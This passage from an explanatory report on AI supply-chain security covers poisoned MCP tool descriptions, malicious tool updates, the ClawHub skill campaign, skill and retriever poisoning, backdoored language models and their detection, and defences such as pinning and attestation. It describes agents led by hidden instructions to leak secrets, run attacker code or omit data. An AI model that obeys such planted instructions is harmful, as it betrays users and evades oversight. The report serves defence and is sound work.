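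| Later version | Behaves honestly until the clinic has approved the tool, then changes it | Any of the above, months after the security review |

Tool poisoning works even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the description of a fake security-check tool includes an instruction to read a private login key before any work with files. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent reads the key with an ordinary file tool, so a log of the session would show only calls to tools the user trusts.

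PolicyLayer describes a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, of one server interfering with another. The agent was connected to a WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server stole the user's entire chat history, which was sent out in a message. Cursor, the program running the agent, displayed that message, but the stolen text was beyond the visible edge of the window. Asking users to approve each message therefore helps only if they can see all of it.

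Poisoned results don't require a malicious server, since a legitimate search tool returns whatever a web page contains. Instructions written for results can also fail in descriptions. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions, where they succeeded in 0.1% of cases against one model. Instructions written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8%. They suggest that a result gets more of the model's attention because it is the newest text in the prompt, whereas a description is one of many. An agent that passes a test with poisoned results may therefore still fail one with poisoned descriptions.

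### How often poisoned descriptions work

MCPTox contains 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. In each case, Wang and colleagues added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted the attack as successful if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode off. Attacks that changed a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. They are probably harder for a model to notice because it still calls the tool the request requires.

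When attacks failed, the model had rarely recognised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. In most failures, the model ignored the hidden instruction. In another 18.9%, it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it would be less stealthy, but the description had still manipulated the model.

They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence supports this well for reasoning but only weakly for model size. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

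Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, present a smaller but more realistic benchmark called MCP-TDP. They ran its 32 cases five times each on eight models. An agent carried out each task in an isolated environment, and the team then checked for physical traces of the attack, such as a new file or a server log entry. The attack's success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed at least 92% of the users' requests on average, so most users would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

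Four models appear in both benchmarks:

| Model | Success rate, MCPTox | Success rate, MCP-TDP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.5% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | 72.3% |

Claude's results differ so much between the two tests that the choice of test matters as much as the choice of model. MCP-TDP counts any harmful effect, whichever tool causes it, and its few cases may be easier. Neither figure estimates how often a real attack would succeed.

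In MCP-TDP, attacks succeeded in 95.2% of cases when they poisoned a tool the agent already had, compared with 82.8% for a new tool. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that agents, like people, trust what is familiar, but the two groups of attacks also used different cover stories, which could explain the difference. The team's claim that protective filters can backfire has even weaker support. A filter lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. With 160 runs per model, that rise is about three runs, which could easily be chance.

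DeepSeek and Claude agents sometimes detected afterwards that the outcome contradicted the user's request and tried to reverse it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. But an agent can't take back a sent message containing a patient's diagnosis.

Every model in both benchmarks dates from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The results show that the weakness was widespread, but not how today's best models would score.

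### Changes after approval

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) describes the "tool update gap." An agent's owner may check a tool before installing it, but the approval usually stays in place when the tool's code changes.

Kan and colleagues wrote a harmless tool that tidies up text, and then a malicious update with the same name, description and function. Whenever an agent used the updated tool, the tool also did something the user hadn't asked for, which was to send out a file of fake passwords, place an order with a test service, or overwrite a research note, depending on the test. They ran 2,100 such tasks in seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all using the model GLM-5.3-Flash. For comparison, they also tested tools whose code was already malicious before installation, and tools with harmful instructions in the description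 instead of the code.

| What the attacker changed | When | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | In an update | 100.0% |
| Description | In an update | 20.2% |
| Code | Before installation | 0% |
| Description | Before installation | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 97.6% for malicious updates, which probably includes further tests with other models and tools. Either way, a rate near 100% is unsurprising because the harmful code runs inside the tool, so the model makes no decision about it and receives only the tidy text it returns. More importantly, all seven programs ran the changed code under the permission they had given the old version. Some ask the user to confirm each use of a tool, but this confirmation covers only the action and not the code behind it.

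The figures for attacks before installation are low because Kan and colleagues added a review that blocked them. The agent programs don't perform this review by default, and without it an attacker wouldn't have to wait for an update. Waiting would still help against an organisation that does its own checks, and it gives a tool time to gain users. One maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux, spent about two years earning trust before inserting a backdoor.

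The 20.2% for changed descriptions averages very different results. Claude Code carried out the extra action in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both used the same model and received the same instructions. The software around a model, including its standing instructions, can evidently determine whether tool poisoning works, so a clinic can't judge its risk from the model alone.

Pinning prevents unexpected updates to a tool that runs on the clinic's own machines, but it also delays legitimate fixes. It doesn't prevent changes to a remote MCP server, whose operator can replace the code at any time without sending the clinic a new version.

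### The ClawHub campaign

Criminals began exploiting skills on a large scale in January 2026.

They targeted users of OpenClaw (previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot), an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub. The security company Snyk (2026) reported that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. ClawHub required no security review or signature, and by default a skill ran with all the agent's permissions, which could include access to the user's files, passwords and messaging accounts.

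According to Secure Blink, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, and the total passed 230 across ClawHub and GitHub by February 1. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

These 335 skills had names that suggested useful add-ons, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos. The software that their instructions listed to install first was Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the malicious skills also spread backdoors and keyloggers, which record what a person types.

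The trick didn't depend on a weakness in language models, since a person who followed the instructions would have installed the same malware. But many attackers also tried to manipulate the agent. All 76 skills that Snyk's staff had confirmed as malicious contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, for example to make the agent disregard security warnings. Snyk advises anyone who installed such a skill to inspect the agent's memory files as well, because instructions left there can remain after the skill is removed.

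OpenClaw's creator responded by letting users report suspicious skills. When Snyk published its findings on February 5, eight of its 76 were still available.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Count | Who counted | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Koi Security, February 1–2 | Skills that Koi judged malicious |
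| About 17% | Bitdefender, early February | Malicious skills among those it analysed from the first few weeks |
| 76 of 3,984 (2%) | Snyk, February 5 | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious |
| 534 of 3,984 (13%) | Snyk, February 5 | Skills with at least one critical problem |
| 1,467 of 3,984 (37%) | Snyk, February 5 | Skills with any security flaw |

The Bitdefender figure comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Snyk's headline describes the 1,467 skills as "malicious payloads", but its own results show that many have ordinary weaknesses, such as a password that an honest author forgot to remove.

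Other published counts of malicious skills are 824 and 1,184. ClawHub grew from fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January to more than 500 in early February, so a later count could easily be higher. A scan of the current registry also misses skills that ClawHub has removed, which a running total still includes. This may be one reason Snyk confirmed fewer malicious skills than Koi had found a few days earlier. Another may be that Snyk required a person to check each one.

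Copies inflate the totals further. Snyk found that one account had published more than 40 skills built to the same pattern, and it counted republished copies separately. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and it can't be used to estimate how many victims there were.

Install counts come closer to measuring victims, but they can overstate the number. In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported on a family of skills with 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installs rather than people, and one person may install several of the skills or install the same one on several machines.

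### Harmful examples in a skill's documentation

A model may refuse a skill that openly tells it to steal passwords. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious approach by putting harmful code into the examples and settings templates in a skill's documentation. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as the recommended way to do a job, so they may copy the harmful code along with the rest.

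The team used a language model to expand 81 expert-designed skills into a collection of 1,070. They gave each skill, along with a routine request to process a file, to eight combinations of agent program and model.

| Agent program | Model | Harmful code written or run | Harmful code run | Tests that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
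| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline range of 11.6% to 33.5% includes cases where the agent wrote harmful code but didn't run it. That code could still do damage if a developer used it later. The agent ran harmful code in 2.3% to 27.1% of tests.

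Errors make two of the rows look safer than they are. With OpenHands and MiniMax-M2.5, 690 of the 1,070 tests crashed or timed out. Among those that finished, the agent wrote or ran harmful code in

$$\frac{16+273}{1070-690}\approx 76\%$$

of cases. The same calculation for Codex gives about 30% instead of 11.6%. The unfinished tests might have turned out differently, so these are rough figures, but the true upper end of the range could be far above 33.5%.

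Qu and colleagues also tried instructions that openly told the agent to carry out the harmful action, and none succeeded. They report this result only for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it should be compared with the 2.3% of harmful examples (25 of 1,070 skills) that ran in the same set-up. Hiding code in examples worked better there, but by a much smaller margin than the headline range suggests.

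Only one of the skills succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. It changed a setting so that pip would also look for packages on a server the attacker controlled. All three models treated this as routine set-up work. A skill can thus enable an ordinary package attack, which might come weeks later and seem unrelated.

The experiment starts with the malicious skill already loaded, so it doesn't measure how often people would install one. After Qu and colleagues reported their findings, the developers of the tested agent programs confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

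### Skills without any code

A skill can be malicious without containing code, because its instructions can lead the agent to write the code. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, wrote 12 skills that describe a harmful step in ordinary prose, as if it were a company rule. Six were meant to make the agent send out the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, and six to make it download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team paired each skill with 50 harmless programming tasks.

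The table shows how often the agent leaked all the targeted data, followed by how often it ran the attacker's program.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% / 39.7% | 43.7% / 5.3% | 77.7% / 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | 56.7% / 52.3% | 37.7% / 2.7% | 63.0% / 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0% / 67.3% | 42.0% / 64.3% | 38.0% / 61.7% |

Claude Code prevented most attempts to run a program when it used two of the models, but hardly any when it used MiniMax-M2.7. It was less effective against data leaks. Liu, Hu and colleagues explain that sending data to an outside server looks like many legitimate tasks, while running a program straight from the internet is more obviously dangerous.

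GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most data on average, but MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's code more often in every agent program. These results don't support the paper's simple ranking, in which better-trained models are more vulnerable because they follow supposed company rules more faithfully. Beyond the cases where it leaked data, MiniMax contacted the attacker's server in another 44% to 53% of cases but sent harmless or incomplete data, sometimes because it had misunderstood the skill's instructions, so its lower leak rates aren't a sign of caution.

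Two automated scanners flagged none of the 12 original skills. The team had designed the skills to contain nothing those scanners look for, so other scanners might still flag them.

### Skills an agent learns from its own work

Some agents write their own skills. After completing several similar tasks, the agent extracts a general method and saves it for later. An attacker who can influence what the agent learns from may be able to corrupt the skill without editing it.

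Obvious attempts to teach an agent a harmful skill mostly fail. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried two existing methods that put harmful behaviour into the agent's records. Only three of 36 attempts produced the intended skill, and the learning system rejected the records as unsafe in 24 cases.

Their own method, SkillPoison, uses only records of tasks that the agent completed correctly. Suppose the clinic's assistant has written fifteen referral letters without a medication list, each time correctly, because the pharmacy had already sent the list. An attacker selects these letters for the assistant to learn from and adds notes saying they succeeded because they left out the list. If the resulting skill says to leave out medication lists but doesn't mention the pharmacy, the assistant will also omit them from letters that need them. Checking the original letters individually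 would reveal no errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with fifteen records per skill, using two learning systems and three types of task:

| Task | Success rate, AutoSkill | Success rate, Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 17.9% | 95.7% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 30.6% | 36.6% |

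The abstract gives only the highest figure. In the test that produced it, the agent's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. With five records instead of fifteen, the success rate was 23.5%.

The attacker needs considerable access, since SkillPoison assumes that they can choose which records the agent learns from and attach notes to them. Someone who controls the software that collects the records could do that, but an outsider who only emails the clinic couldn't. The tests measured wrong answers, not stolen data or unauthorised messages. For a clinic, a skill that produces wrong referral letters could still be more dangerous, because there would be no stolen password or unfamiliar server in the logs to reveal the attack.

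## Can a downloaded model be a compromised dependency?

A downloaded model may run an attacker's code when software loads it, much as a malicious package does. Even if the file contains no malicious code, someone may have trained the model to misbehave under certain conditions. A scanner that looks for malicious code can't tell whether a clinic's embedding model will rank the right patient notes first.

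### Files that run code when they load

Although a model's weights are only numbers and loading them shouldn't require running code, Python developers have long saved models with pickle, a format that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object when it opens the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can import functions from the user's computer and call them. An attacker can therefore make a model file run a command of their choice.

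PyTorch, a common neural network library, now limits this. According to Unit 42, PyTorch loads only weights by default, and if a user turns pickle loading on, it still restricts the file to an approved list of functions. Such limits can also block harmless models; Qin and colleagues report that one restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252. A developer whose model won't load may be tempted to turn the protection off.

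Some publishers also ship their own Python code with the weights, which users have to allow to run, for example by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who hides extra logic in this code. If the clinic fine-tuned such a model on patient notes and offered it as a service, the attacker could extract secrets from the notes just by sending it questions.

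An attacker can also change a language model's behaviour through its chat template, a file that formats a conversation the way the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that this attack requires no access to the model's training.

### Names that a stranger can take over

Hugging Face identifies each model by the publisher's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that requests the model by name then downloads the replacement.

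Users would probably notice that the original had disappeared, because their software would stop working until the stranger replaced it. They would get no such warning if the publisher had first transferred the model to another account. Suppose a larger company buys the maker of the clinic's embedding model, moves the model to its own account and closes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so the clinic's software keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the clinic gets the attacker's model without interruption.

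Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose publishers no longer existed. On each platform, they took over one of these publishers' names, deployed their own model and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Google's platform, that environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the system. Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment. Other software that requests models only by name is still at risk. Pinning a model to a cryptographic hash would make the clinic's software reject the substitute.

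### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a format from Hugging Face that stores only weights and descriptive data. It contains no instructions for rebuilding objects, so it removes the danger of pickle.

The software that reads the file can still have flaws. Unit 42 examined three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce, and a team at Apple and a Swiss university. All three, including two that worked only with safetensors, passed settings supplied with a model to a function that could run any Python code named in those settings. The developers of all three have fixed the flaws, and Unit 42 had found no attacks that used them by December 2025. Almost 50 other libraries may be worth checking because they use the same configuration tool, Hydra, in some way.

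Safetensors also has no effect on custom code in the same repository, or on what the model has learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the format and the usual scanners deal only with code that runs during loading.

### How common are unsafe files, and do scanners catch them?

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

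This figure measures exposure rather than attacks. The team inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. It also found nothing malicious in 685 files that had no valid scan result. However, the survey covered only popular repositories, so it would have missed malicious models with few downloads.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested the scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless artificial cases. The last column shows how often each scanner raised a false alarm in tests by Qin and colleagues, who used mostly real models. It counts only the files each scanner managed to scan.

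| Scanner | Cases with a verdict | Malicious cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | – |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 99.6% |
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | – | – | – | 25.4% |

Every verdict from ModelScan was correct, but it gave no verdict for 48 of the 70 malicious cases. A team that treated a missing verdict as a pass would have loaded all 48. ModelAudit flagged every malicious case but also nearly every harmless one, so its warnings did little to separate the two groups. The warnings on harmless cases had some basis, because Lan and colleagues built many of those cases with features that could also run malicious code.

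A "Safe" label can also mean that no scanner supported the file's format. Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners and displays the most severe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading two malicious files in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Both files received the label "Safe".

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that traces what a pickle file would do without running the risky steps, then asks a language model whether those steps look like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The test favours DITTO, because the team assembled the files and included a type of attack they had discovered. An attacker might also try prompt injection, since the language model reads text taken from the file.

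### Embedding models that favour an attacker's passages

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in its input. In an embedding model, the trigger can move a question's embedding close to that of a passage the attacker has chosen. The database then ranks that passage first, even though its software is working correctly. If the passage contains a prompt injection, the attacker can also influence the language model.

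Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used ordinary grammatical errors as the trigger. They trained a retriever, a model that embeds questions and passages for search, on questions paired with passages that answer them. Training of this kind minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(q,k_i)/\tau}}$$

Here, s is the similarity between two embeddings, q is the question, p is the correct passage, the kᵢ are wrong passages, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the question moves closer to the correct passage and further from the wrong ones.

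The team added errors to both the question and the correct passage in 20% of the training pairs. Every question was still paired with its correct passage, so a reviewer would have found no false pairings. But most of the wrong passages contained no errors, so errors in a passage were a clue that it was the correct one. The model learned to match questions containing errors with passages containing errors, regardless of subject.

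The attacker also needs passages in the collection being searched. Long and colleagues added errors to 10,000 of 21 million Wikipedia passages, or 0.048%, and treated these as the attacker's. They counted the attack as successful if at least one of these passages appeared in the top five results. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct passage appeared in the top five.

| Question set | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success, correct questions | Attack success, faulty questions |
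|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 59.5% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| TREC | 69.9% | 68.9% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 1.5% | 52.2% |

The two accuracy columns are for correctly written questions and differ by about one percentage point at most, so a clinic that tested the model only with such questions would have no reason to reject it. But in one example, a question with errors in it about the height of a *Harry Potter* actor returned an advertisement for a skirt.

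The main results don't include a clean model's performance on the faulty questions, so the errors themselves may account for a small part of the attack's success. Success also depends on which wrong passages are used during training, which an attacker who only poisons the data can't control. When the team used only wrong passages that closely resembled the question, success on WebQuestions rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. But the attacker's passages also appeared for 14.5% of correctly written questions, which would make the attack easier to notice.

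An attacker who supplies the finished model can make it return a chosen article without adding any passages. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) poisoned about 9% of the training examples for two retrievers so that they would return an existing article about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". They then connected each retriever to an agent that writes its own follow-up searches. The article appeared in the top three results of every search for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions. It kept appearing because the system attached the original question, including the trigger, to each new search.

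The agent's F1 scores were 22 to 30 points lower on questions with the trigger than on the same questions without it. Without the trigger, the backdoor lowered scores by at most 2.4 points. In a clinic that indexes public medical guidelines alongside its notes, a version of this attack could make the model promote an outdated dosing guideline.

The one visible sign was that the cathedral article also appeared for about 2% to 3% of questions without the trigger, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. A clinic that counts how often each document appears in its search results might notice a similar pattern.

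Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried this on a backdoor that pushes useful passages down the ranking. After five rounds of training on 27,500 clean examples, the F1 score for triggered questions on one dataset had only changed from 25.6 to 25.5.

### Poisoned training data and genuine signatures

A developer can also unknowingly publish a backdoored model if an attacker has planted documents in its training data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model is small and stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a study in which further training on 100 malicious examples, for about an hour on one GPU, was enough to undo a model's safety training. These results concern models that write text, and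 don't show how few examples would corrupt an embedding model.

A digital signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the file was signed. It shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing does help against a stranger who takes over a publisher's abandoned name, because the stranger doesn't have the publisher's key.

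### Tests for hidden triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with markers from its chat template and searches the output for phrases that might be triggers. It then checks whether each phrase draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes the model's output unusually predictable.

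*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as *Harry Potter*. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. Other triggers may be even harder to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone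 trains the model further, or when several short strings appear at different points in a conversation.

Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes made by further training affect each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that token's scores in a few clean models trained from the same base:

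$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models. It failed completely against an adaptive attacker who trained the model to keep this score low, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Reading weights also becomes less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a method that separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 for models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme. Searching for inputs that activate a backdoor worked better on larger models, but required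 much more computing. They consider complete removal unsolved, and call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers is so large.

A defender can also watch for the bad behaviour itself. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that compares a model's answers with normal ones, but the test covered only one backdoored model.

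Most of this work is of limited use for checking the clinic's embedding model. Microsoft designed its scanner for models that generate text. An embedding model produces only numbers, so it can't reveal memorised examples in the same way. However, Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on their backdoored retrievers. Several could distinguish triggered questions from ordinary ones, but an attacker who prepared for such detectors made most of them less effective and kept the backdoor working.

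## How can a team check a component before trusting it?

No test can yet show that a downloaded model, package or skill is harmless, but a team can apply several checks that each stop some attacks. The clinic would run these checks in order of increasing effort, starting with a list of its components and ending with a person reading them.

### Listing what the assistant uses

An inventory lists every package, model, tool and skill the assistant depends on. A program can generate the package list from the lockfile, usually as a software bill of materials (SBOM). The clinic would add its model files, MCP servers and skills, and record each component's source, exact version and approver, and the data and passwords it can reach.

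An inventory speeds up the response to an attack, though it doesn't stop one. When Microsoft confirmed the agent-framework compromise, a clinic with an inventory could have searched it for the two malicious versions, including any in stored container images, instead of inspecting every machine.

Agents install packages so often that a list of them quickly goes out of date. Bloom Security, a security company, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). The higher figure is about 17 packages every working day, so software has to record installations as they happen. An inventory also can't cover what runs elsewhere, so the clinic can list its remote calendar server but not the packages on it.

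### Pinning by hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. When the clinic approves a component, it stores the hash. The installer later recalculates it and continues only if

$$H(\text{downloaded file})=H(\text{approved file})$$

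This stops an attacker from replacing an approved file and keeps a hijacker's new release from being installed automatically. It would have protected the 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations that automatically fetched the newest version in March. For a model, the clinic should also hash any custom code, settings and chat template that come with the weights. For a skill, it should hash the whole folder, since an attacker can hide harmful code in an example.

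Pinning doesn't help if the component was already malicious when the clinic approved it. It also blocks legitimate updates until somebody approves them. Kan and colleagues tested a looser rule that automatically accepts an update if the new file is similar enough to the old one. They scored 40 legitimate updates and three malicious ones by how much the file had changed. The legitimate updates scored 1 to 221, and the malicious ones scored 145, 156 and 233. A limit strict enough to reject all three malicious updates also rejected 22 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature. A limit that accepted all the legitimate updates also accepted two malicious ones. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger because a few lines of code are enough to steal a file.

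### Waiting before installing a new release

Many malicious releases disappear within hours, so a team can avoid them by waiting before installing new releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that the package managers pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv introduced such waiting periods in 2025 and 2026. GitHub says that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

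Suppose the clinic waits seven days before installing a new release, and an attacker publishes a malicious version of one of its packages at 9:00 on a Monday. If the registry removes it after 2 hours and 32 minutes, as PyPI did with LiteLLM, it is gone by 11:32. The clinic wouldn't have installed it until the following Monday. A one-day wait would have been enough in this case and for agent-framework, whose malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes.

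If the Monday release instead fixes a serious flaw, like the one in Chroma, the same rule leaves the clinic exposed for seven extra days, during which attackers can study the fix to learn how the flaw works. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. It recognises them by a published security advisory, so an attacker can't skip the wait by calling a release urgent. But a fix released before its advisory would still have to wait.

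A seven-day wait is shorter than the delays many teams already have. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed security flaws. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot, and 10.4 days for those that had set it up to propose every new version. A team that automates its updates could therefore add a seven-day wait and still get most fixes sooner than before.

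Waiting protects a team only if somebody finds the malware in time. SafeDep's scanner detected the agent-framework malware without needing reports from victims, but the March LiteLLM malware drew attention because it crashed the machines of people who had installed it. If everyone had waited a week, that discovery might have come a week later too. Patient attackers can also outlast the wait. The backdoor in XZ Utils was in released versions for about five weeks before anyone noticed it.

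The clinic also needs to apply the rule in the right place, because Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, and an unpinned build can still download a version that is five minutes old. Waiting doesn't help with remote services, because their operators decide when to update them.

### Attestation and signing

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not where it came from. A provenance attestation fills this gap by linking the file's hash to the source code and build process that produced it. Three systems contribute to this:

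- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines what an attestation should contain and how well a project should protect its build system.
- Sigstore provides signatures without permanent keys. It issues a certificate that lasts for minutes, ties it to an identity such as a particular GitHub workflow (an automated build script), and records the signature in a public log.
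- Trusted publishing controls who can upload. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish a package, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived credential. On npm, packages published this way include an attestation by default, according to GitHub (2025).

Together, these systems make it harder to use a stolen publishing token. An attacker who uploads a file from their own machine, as in the March LiteLLM attack, can't produce an attestation from the project's normal build. But this protects users only if they or their installers refuse releases without an attestation.

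Attestation doesn't stop an attacker who gets into the build process itself. This happened repeatedly in 2026, even before the October attack on LiteLLM:

- In May, an attacker proposed a code change to TanStack, a set of web development tools. As SLSA (2026) explains, an automated check ran the proposed code with the trusted project's permissions. The code tampered with stored files that the release workflow later used, took that workflow's identity token from memory, and published directly to npm.
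- In June, attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages from a temporary branch, a side copy of the source code. Proulx (2026) found that npm accepted them because the trust setting named a workflow file but not the branch it had to be on.
- In August, ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen all had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).
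- In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another npm package with valid provenance, as Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported.

The Red Hat attestations accurately recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. A team should therefore compare each attestation with the repository, branch and workflow it expects, as well as checking that the signature is valid. That comparison probably wouldn't have exposed the TanStack attack, which went through the project's real release workflow. GitHub has since changed the default settings that let untrusted code run with a project's permissions and alter its stored build files.

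### How npm's trusted publishing failed

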